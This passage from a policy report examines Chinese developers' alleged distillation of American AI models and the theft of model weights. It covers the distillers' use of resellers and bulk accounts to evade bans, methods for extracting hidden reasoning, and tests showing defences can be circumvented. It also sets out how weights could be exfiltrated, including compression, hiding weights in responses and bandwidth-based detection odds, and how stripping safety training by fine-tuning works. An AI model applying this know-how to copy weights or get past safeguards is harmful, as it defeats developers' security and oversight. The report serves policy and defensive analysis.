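Lambert's assumption may be too high. The examples R1 wrote for its students averaged about 5,000 tokens each. Requests in a long agent task contain more text, but much of it usually repeats earlier steps, so adding up the requests counts the same words many times. Developers also discard a lot of text, and Lambert explains that most distillation uses many generated tokens to refine existing data into a few good ones. But even at 1,000 useful tokens per exchange, 65 million exchanges would produce more than three times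 as much text as Olmo 3's dataset. Under any plausible assumption, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot would have enough text to fine-tune a large model.

DeepSeek's campaign shows why volume is a poor guide to effect. Lambert calls its 150,000 exchanges barely an experiment, probably run by a small team, and expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Yet at the top of the range, they contain nearly as many tokens as the examples that greatly improved R1's students. Lambert is probably right about this campaign because DeepSeek, unlike those students, already had a strong reasoning model. A less advanced outsider could gain far more from the same data.

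### The American agencies' advisory and its dates

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development and greatly reduced their costs and development time.

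They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies valued American outputs but weaker evidence of how much those outputs improved their models. A developer may spend heavily on something that saves it a few weeks, especially if the alternative is chips it can't legally buy.

The advisory names the American models it describes as teachers, so some of the dates can be checked. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model underlying R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after both releases.

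| Alleged teacher | Public release | First version of V3 or R1 released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 (six days later) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 (about two weeks later) |
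| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, which is too late even for the period the agencies give. They may have meant "V3" and "R1" to include all the later updates, in which case most of the list is possible. The list would then be evidence about the updates, not the original R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025.

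The only models on the list that could have been used for the original R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version of one of them, and none of these reasons at length before answering. The list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was available before R1. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning when R1 came out, so the agencies may have had evidence about o1 that they left out. Even so, DeepSeek's test on an older Alibaba model showed that some reasoning ability can emerge without examples from a reasoning model.

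The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. This is possible, but the timing is tight. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Fable 5 arrived in June 2026 and K3 came out in mid-July. Moonshot had at most about six weeks, and Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide for part of that time because of US restrictions imposed on 12 June. Fable's answers almost certainly played no part in K3's pretraining, but they could have gone into the last rounds of fine-tuning. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a developer can move that fast.

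The White House attributes K3 only partly to distillation. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House also accused Moonshot of training the model on banned American chips in Thailand.

Some entries in the advisory hardly involve restricted capabilities. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. This may have helped MiniMax considerably, but it is ordinary use of a product and would help even if MiniMax never trained on the tool's output.

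### What Chinese documents show

Reuters provides evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. It examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results in November. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries those results, reports that researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, that companies built software to automate the process, and that specialist staff prepared the material for training.

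The projects Reuters describes were fairly modest. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

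GPT-4o was almost two years old by the time of the Meituan paper. In all three projects, researchers gave particular skills to existing models, which is much easier than building a frontier model. An earlier Reuters review, which MyJoyOnline published, found more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers used the outputs of American models to train small, specialised ones. These documents show that distillation is common in China, but not that the best Chinese models depend on it. Companies would be unlikely to publish evidence of such dependence.

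A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because an American model answers a hard question once and a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, largely to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

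### China's reply and American use of Chinese models

China rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who dismissed the accusations as groundless. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to questions.

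Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was standard practice but that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

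The commerce ministry also claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. There is better evidence that American companies build products on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers do so. eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce* reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service and Pinterest uses Chinese models for recommendations. Price is a large part of the attraction. A Mozilla executive estimates in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. When Washington considered restrictions, nearly 200 American start-ups asked it not to cut off access to open Chinese models.

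Airbnb's use of Qwen supports China's argument that borrowing between developers is normal, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Alibaba published Qwen's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic tried to keep Chinese developers out and they found ways around the restriction.

Open weights also matter to a coalition because they pass a leak on to everyone. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If an outsider distils a project's model and publishes the result, every other outsider benefits without contacting the project. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about Chinese developers, who can freely distil from whichever of them got the American outputs first. A project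 that blocks 19 out of 20 outsiders may therefore have protected very little.

### Core of the strategy or one factor among several

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

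Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how large a role distillation plays, but that it is unlikely to be the only or even the primary factor. She said it can speed up or replace certain phases of development, but that several other factors are at least as important. Lambert accepts in Interconnects that distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own. But he doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on their lag in months.

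The two sides largely agree that distillation helps make up for a shortage of chips. CNAS argues that it spares Chinese developers' limited chips because American data centres generate the training data. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute, and notes that getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. Distillation would then be worth most to outsiders that have money and skilled staff but few chips, which describes the Chinese companies well.

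The newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Interconnects) attributes the campaigns to a shortage of data. American developers pay specialist firms millions of dollars for examples written and checked by experts. China has no comparable industry, and a team there that tried local suppliers found the quality poor. Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore turn to American models, while large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. On this view, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, because hiring experts to write examples is much easier than making advanced chips. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens the argument, since Alibaba has many other businesses and allegedly ran the largest campaign.

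The history of the gap is also evidence against distillation as the main cause. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks that the Chinese lag fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The known campaigns began in late 2024, after most of the narrowing, and the gap widened while they were under way. However, earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later ones. SCSP warns that the index can't show how much of the gains came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

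More direct evidence appeared in late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. Moonshot has also slowed down, according to Constantin, and has started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. The delays and Moonshot's switch to other models suggest that distillation's contribution was not negligible.

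Both companies kept making progress, though. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The reports contain no comparable forecast for losing access to American models. They suggest that safeguards have so far delayed these companies by weeks or months, but the sources are anonymous and the safeguards are recent.

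The evidence supports Toner's view better than the agencies'. Several Chinese companies very probably distilled American models on a large scale, and this probably helped them most with coding and agent skills, which they targeted most heavily. The agencies' stronger claim would require evidence about what the models could have done without the distilled data.

### What data would settle it

An experiment inside one of the accused companies would give the clearest answer. Moonshot, for example, could fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one with the American outputs and one without, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. The difference between the resulting models would be the contribution of that data. This would cost much less than training two models separately, because both versions would share their pretraining. A fair test would also let Moonshot spend the money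 saved by forgoing the American outputs on the best substitute, such as examples written by experts or by its own earlier models, because otherwise the result would overstate what a ban could achieve.

Training records would be the next best evidence, because they would show how many tokens came from each American model, at what stage the developer used them and how many it discarded. A court case or a leak might make the records public, but the companies have no obvious reason to publish them.

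American developers could also release more than the totals and broad subjects that Anthropic has published. A breakdown of tokens by date and skill would allow a comparison with later Chinese models. Suppose a company had collected millions of coding answers but hardly any in medicine. If its next model improved much more in coding than in medicine, and more than similar models from companies that had collected nothing, distillation would be a likely cause. According to Just Security, a law and security publication, the gains are likely to vary with the skill, the student model and the developer's ability to use the data, so one comparison would not settle the question for every company.

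The delays in late 2026 give some evidence of how much distillation contributed, but two things changed at almost the same time. On 19 November, soon after the safeguards became stricter, a US rule began to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot trains its models on rented overseas computing, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre of Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.AI in 2027, the chip rule is the more likely reason. If they slow down about equally, losing access to American models for distillation becomes a better explanation.

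## Attempts to stop distillation and what they cost

A developer can interfere with distillation by turning away suspicious customers, changing what customers receive, looking for traces of its own model in rival models, or keeping a model from the public. All four measures also affect people who don't plan to train a model, which limits how strictly a developer can apply them.

### Controlling who has an account

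Distillers need accounts to get answers from a model. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend that developers verify the identity of API customers, especially heavy users, much as banks do. They also recommend slowing down or blocking accounts that behave like distillers, and suing resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list warning signs, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. The agencies say Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

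Resellers make these checks much less effective. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that replacements for the accounts Anthropic banned appeared within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic now reacts faster. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began distilling, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). But the accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign were no busier than a programmer's, so a usage limit low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary customers. Identity checks would exclude customers who can't or don't want to provide documents.

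*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets a distiller keep its accounts but makes the extra ones less useful. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it normally answers the same question differently each time, and that variety helps train a student model. Under this defence, the provider sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts each account's requests in each group. The group and the count then determine the random numbers used to pick tokens. If two accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, the model uses the same random numbers for both and tends to give similar answers. A single account never gets the same numbers twice, so its answers are statistically the same as they would be without the defence.

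Suppose a distiller has K accounts and sends T requests from each. Normally it collects KT independent examples, and the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new questions shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With the defence, if the questions fall into N groups, with N much smaller than K, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(NT), and imperfect grouping adds some error. A distiller with 10,000 accounts and questions in 100 groups would learn roughly as if it had 100 accounts. If its questions covered 10,000 groups, the defence would have little effect.

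Diao and colleagues tested this with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher that answered ten wordings of each training question. To simulate grouping errors, they had wordings of the same question share random numbers only 70 percent of the time. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary distillation | With the defence | Share of gain lost |
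|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The student models kept more than half of the gain in every test. People with one account lose nothing, but researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues therefore advise providers to give these researchers separate access. The protection is weaker against a distiller that wants broad ability, because its questions fall into many groups. It could also weaken if the distiller worked out how the provider forms the groups.

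### Changing what the model returns

Developers hide a model's reasoning because a student model learns more from it than from the answers alone. According to 许, Anthropic found that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Using summaries lowered the score, but 71.8 percent is still high. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of the gain the summaries prevented.

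Hidden reasoning can also leak. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that extracted it from encrypted responses and another that rebuilt useful reasoning from answers and short summaries. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one countermeasure. On several recent Claude models, new API accounts cannot edit the conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this restriction applies to all API accounts.

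Anthropic also runs a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. If the classifier blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, each successful attempt costs the distiller a hundred times as much as it would if blocked requests were free.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the measures together cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The remainder could still be useful. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumes, the alleged Alibaba campaign produced at least 288 billion tokens. One percent of that is about 3 billion, not far below the roughly 4 billion on which DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning tokens (Deccan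 Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026), while the 288 billion covers all text. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to notice.

Attempts to stop distillation also burden customers. Developers who edit earlier context for legitimate reasons have to change their software. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but a company that sends 100,000 a day could still have up to 100 blocked, and would pay for them. Anthropic itself turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. 许 reports that Anthropic admits the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since distillers are paying customers.

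A provider can also alter the answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing so. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher answered 10,000 prompts, a program altered the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the result. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the teacher's score after the same alteration, which reflects the quality a paying customer would get.

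| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Most of these defences hurt customers more than the student model. Wrong answers lowered the teacher's maths score by 18 points and the student's by about one. Removing the working was the only defence that had a large effect on the student, and only in maths.

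The 12.6 percent in the last row is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its answer. The procedure probably lost or garbled many answers too, in which case the result overstates both the protection and the loss of accuracy. A service that hides its model's reasoning and returns the answer avoids most of that loss. Jiang's coding tasks were short functions, in which the code shows most of the logic. That may be why the missing explanations made no difference there, while Anthropic's student models did worse with summaries on real software.

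Antidistillation sampling, a subtler defence, changes which tokens the model picks. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens should make a student trained on them worse, and favours those. In the original evaluation, a student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20 percent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that routine clean-up of the collected text raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure. Libon and colleagues argue that a result for any such defence means little unless it is reported along with how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do. They fear that governments and companies will rely on defences that fail against a better-equipped distiller.

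The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic already does something similar, with its API silently adding made-up tools to the model's instructions in some sessions. Providers may mistakenly suspect ordinary customers and give them slightly worse answers. Those customers may never find out, so they may not know to complain as they could if their requests were blocked.

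### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark can provide evidence of distillation but can't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to generate the random numbers that determine which tokens the model picks. Each answer looks normal, but anyone with the key can find a pattern across many answers. A student model trained on the answers picks up a faint version of the pattern. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. Kimi K3 came out in July, too early to have learned from this marked text.

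Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, developed a way to detect the pattern using only text from the suspect model. They take a small model, called the probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. They do the same with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used. Next they subtract the changes that unmarked models also produce, which mostly reflect the subject and the format. Finally they rank all 1,000 keys by how well each matches the suspect. If the suspect never learned from the teacher, the real key is equally likely to land in any position, so the probability of a rank at least this high by luck is

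p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

The researchers trained 1,200 student models on watermarked maths solutions for each version of the watermark, starting from 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They set the test to wrongly flag one in 1,000 models that had not been trained on watermarked solutions. It detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one token of context, and 45 percent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students that went undetected had learned little maths.

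The test works much less well on a student trained on a mixture of sources. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the training examples were marked. Further fine-tuning on unmarked data also hid most of the signal, although reinforcement learning did not. An audit also has to cover the subject the student copied, because students that had copied maths usually passed an audit on code. A large developer combines several teachers' outputs with its own data and trains in many stages, so the 79 percent probably overstates how well the method would work against Moonshot or Alibaba.

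The watermark doesn't reduce the quality of customers' answers, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it does reduce their privacy somewhat, since whoever holds the key can tell that a text came from Claude. The provider has to generate about 512,000 answers, 512 for each key, before it can audit its first suspect. A positive result is useful only if someone can act on it.

### Keeping a model from the public

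A provider can withhold part of a service. Libon and colleagues note that many providers stopped returning token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. Lambert, in Interconnects, describes a more drastic option, in which a developer that regards distillation as an extreme risk offers its best model only inside its own products. Other companies could then not build on the model, and outsiders could still collect some answers through a shared subscription to a chat product. Lambert expects no leading developer to give up its API soon.

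Withholding a model entirely is the only defence that leaves distillers nothing to collect. Its effect is hard to test, but MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model gives some idea of how soon distillers start after a release. If they generally start within a day or so, each month that a developer delays public release sets them back about a month. A shared project that gave each model to its members six months before selling it would therefore protect their exclusive access from distillation for at least those six months, plus the time outsiders need to collect answers and train on them.

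During those six months, the project would earn nothing from outsiders because they would not have access to the model. Sales matter a great deal to private developers. Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A state-funded project could manage with less revenue, but its members would have to pay the difference. Higher dues would make membership less attractive, offsetting some of what the project gained by withholding its models.

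### What the law can reach

Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but a contract claim is weak when the customer is a reseller using a false name. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines the alternatives under US law. Copyright requires a human author, so it seldom covers text that a model wrote. Patents don't help either, because a distiller can copy a model's behaviour without using a patented method.

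Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, so ordinary answers, which any customer can obtain, are hard to protect. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic's October announcement weakens that premise, because the company reported that distillers had been extracting reasoning and measured a fall in the amount. A trade-secret claim limited to hidden reasoning therefore looks stronger now, but it remains untested. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit with a comparable claim, which settled before a court ruled on it.

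Sokhansanj finds the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, more promising. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act, but a distiller that opens false accounts to get around a ban may still violate it. Even then, Just Security points out that indictments of people in China are hard to enforce.

### Government measures and the state of the talks

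American policy has so far relied mostly on cooperation between companies. In early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they and Microsoft had founded in 2023 for safety research. A reseller that spreads its requests over three companies may look harmless to each, but the companies can detect it by combining their records. Rivals that share information risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj proposes a narrow exemption. Sharing could also harm customers, because if one company wrongly suspects a customer, the others could too.

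On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum called NSTM-4. According to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), he called for more information sharing between government and companies, common defences, and a search for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. He also accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development and promised to make American AI widely available abroad. Both positions are in tension with tighter control of accounts.

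Two bills in Congress address distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, would authorise sanctions. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides sponsored in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for defending models. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal exchange among developers of open models (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

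The Commerce Department could act without a new law by adding the Chinese companies to its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Just Security argues that it should, because technical defences alone leave a distiller with almost nothing to lose. The article proposes starting with the Entity List, then cutting the companies off from American cloud computing, and freezing their assets only if they carry on. At each step, the government would tell the companies what they must do to get the measures lifted.

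China could reply strongly by restricting exports of rare earths, some of which the United States can hardly refine itself. Fudan University says restrictions on Chinese developers may hurt them at first but push them to innovate faster later. Diplomacy has produced little beyond the inconclusive talks in Chengdu in July.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Anyone whose account looks legitimate can use a model on general sale. Lambert concludes in Interconnects that preventing distillation entirely seems almost impossible, and would rather restrict chips. Requests can come from any number of accounts and resellers, which makes them much harder to control than chip shipments. Developers also need to sell access, and as long as they do, someone will train on the outputs.

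The NSA, CISA and FBI aim for less than full prevention. They want companies to reduce what distillers get for their effort, and a partial defence can do that. Whitesides similarly argues that every month of delay gives more time to build safeguards. The agencies' advice is compatible with Lambert's claim about full prevention. The disagreement is over whether the delay is worth the burden on providers and their customers.

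The safeguards appear to have caused only a short delay so far. They helped to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 beyond November, but a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company had still hoped to release it by the end of the year, until the new limits on overseas computing threatened to push it into 2027. If that account is right, the safeguards delayed Z.AI by weeks and the chip rule may delay it by months, which supports Lambert's preference for restricting chips.

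Harrigan told CyberScoop that other countries can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend. If so, their total costs would have to rise ten- to twentyfold before copying stopped being cheaper. Anthropic may have raised the price of its own model's reasoning by that much, but API bills are only part of the cost of building a model. A distiller can also turn to other companies' models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google's and Meta's. Anthropic therefore wants other providers to adopt similar defences.

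A shared project would have the same problem among its own members. If each member could resell model access to its own companies and citizens, outsiders would buy from the member with the weakest checks. Members would need common rules on accounts, shared records of suspicious use, and some way to deal with a government that let its resellers cheat. They could avoid much of this by not selling access to anyone outside the project, but that would give outsiders more reason to steal the model's weights.

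## Theft of model weights

An outsider that steals a model's weights avoids every defence against distillation. It runs the model on its own chips, so the developer can't close its account, slow down its requests or hide the model's reasoning. But weights are easier to guard than answers, because a developer has to give customers the model's answers but not its weights.

### What a thief gets

A weight file is worth more than any collection of the model's answers, even one of the same size. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2.8 terabytes. On Lambert's assumption, the alleged Alibaba campaign collected 288 to 720 billion tokens, or 1.2 to 2.9 terabytes of text at about four characters per token. Alibaba could use that text only to improve a model it had already built, whereas a weight file of similar size would have given it Claude itself.

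The thief can also retrain the model. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the result widely. Developers sometimes also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledges in its February 2026 risk report that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the effect by fine-tuning.

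Other safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited customers could use. The difference was that the programs around Fable blocked more requests. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have got Mythos as well.

A stolen model is also more useful for training other models than one behind an API, because the thief can read its probabilities and all of its reasoning. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate a trillion tokens, more than the highest estimate for the Alibaba campaign, for less than $5 million. A larger model may cost more, but a thief able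 to run it could still easily produce enough text to train its own models.

### What a thief still lacks

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights still needs a lot of chips to serve it. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a 2.8-terabyte model would fill 35 of them before processing any requests. A few hundred chips would be enough to serve a government's scientists or intelligence officers, but not a whole economy. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights while a model is running, therefore goes too far for frontier models when it argues that a competitor could serve a stolen copy at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the owner's advantage entirely.

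The membership premium left after a theft therefore depends on what members use the model for. If they mainly use it to raise productivity across millions of jobs, an outsider with few chips gets little of that benefit. But the outsider gets nearly all the benefit of using it for tasks that a small group can do, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's software.

The thief also has only the version it copied. *AI Security Priorities* says a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That may be true on the day of the theft, but the gap opens again when the project finishes its next model. A thief that copied the newest model once a year and could not improve it would be six months behind on average, because its lag would grow from zero to a year between thefts. To do better, it would have to train the stolen model further, which takes chips and a capable team. RAND suggests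 that a thief might work out the model's design from the structure of its weights, but the file contains no record of the failed experiments or the reasons for the developer's choices. An outsider close to the frontier could make much better use of a stolen model than one that had never trained a large model.

### Why the size of the file helps the defender

The time needed to copy a model over a network is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 2.8-terabyte file contains 22.4 trillion bits.

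| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 8.5 months |

A slower connection gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Suppose the developer's monitoring has a 20 percent chance of detecting the copying on any given day. At 100 megabits per second, copying takes 2.6 days, and the thief finishes unnoticed 56 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 2.6). At 10 megabits per second, the thief finishes unnoticed 0.3 percent of the time. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems for this reason, according to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. At one megabit per second, a successor model would probably be on sale before the thief had the whole file.

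Compressing the weights to half their size would raise a thief's chance of transferring them unnoticed at 100 megabits per second from 56 to 75 percent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression methods designed for theft can shorten the transfer significantly. The paper also examines defences, including making weights harder to compress and changing them over time so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together.

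A developer that sells access to its model can't cut off outgoing traffic, because the model's answers have to reach customers. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model would really have produced the answers being sent. The aim is to increase the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

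Some of the experts RAND consulted considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits don't stop a thief who carries out a storage device or finds another copy with weaker protection. Such copies are hard to avoid for a popular model. *CloakLM* points out that developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters they control tightly, but serve them from many places, some rented or shared with other companies.

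### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, gives governments and developers a common scale for discussing these risks. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government officials and security staff from frontier developers. The report defines five categories of attacker and a security level (SL) that should stop each one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, applies the same scale to unpublished methods. The table pairs each level with the resources RAND assumes for a single operation.

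| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of the attacker | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Commercial security products, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
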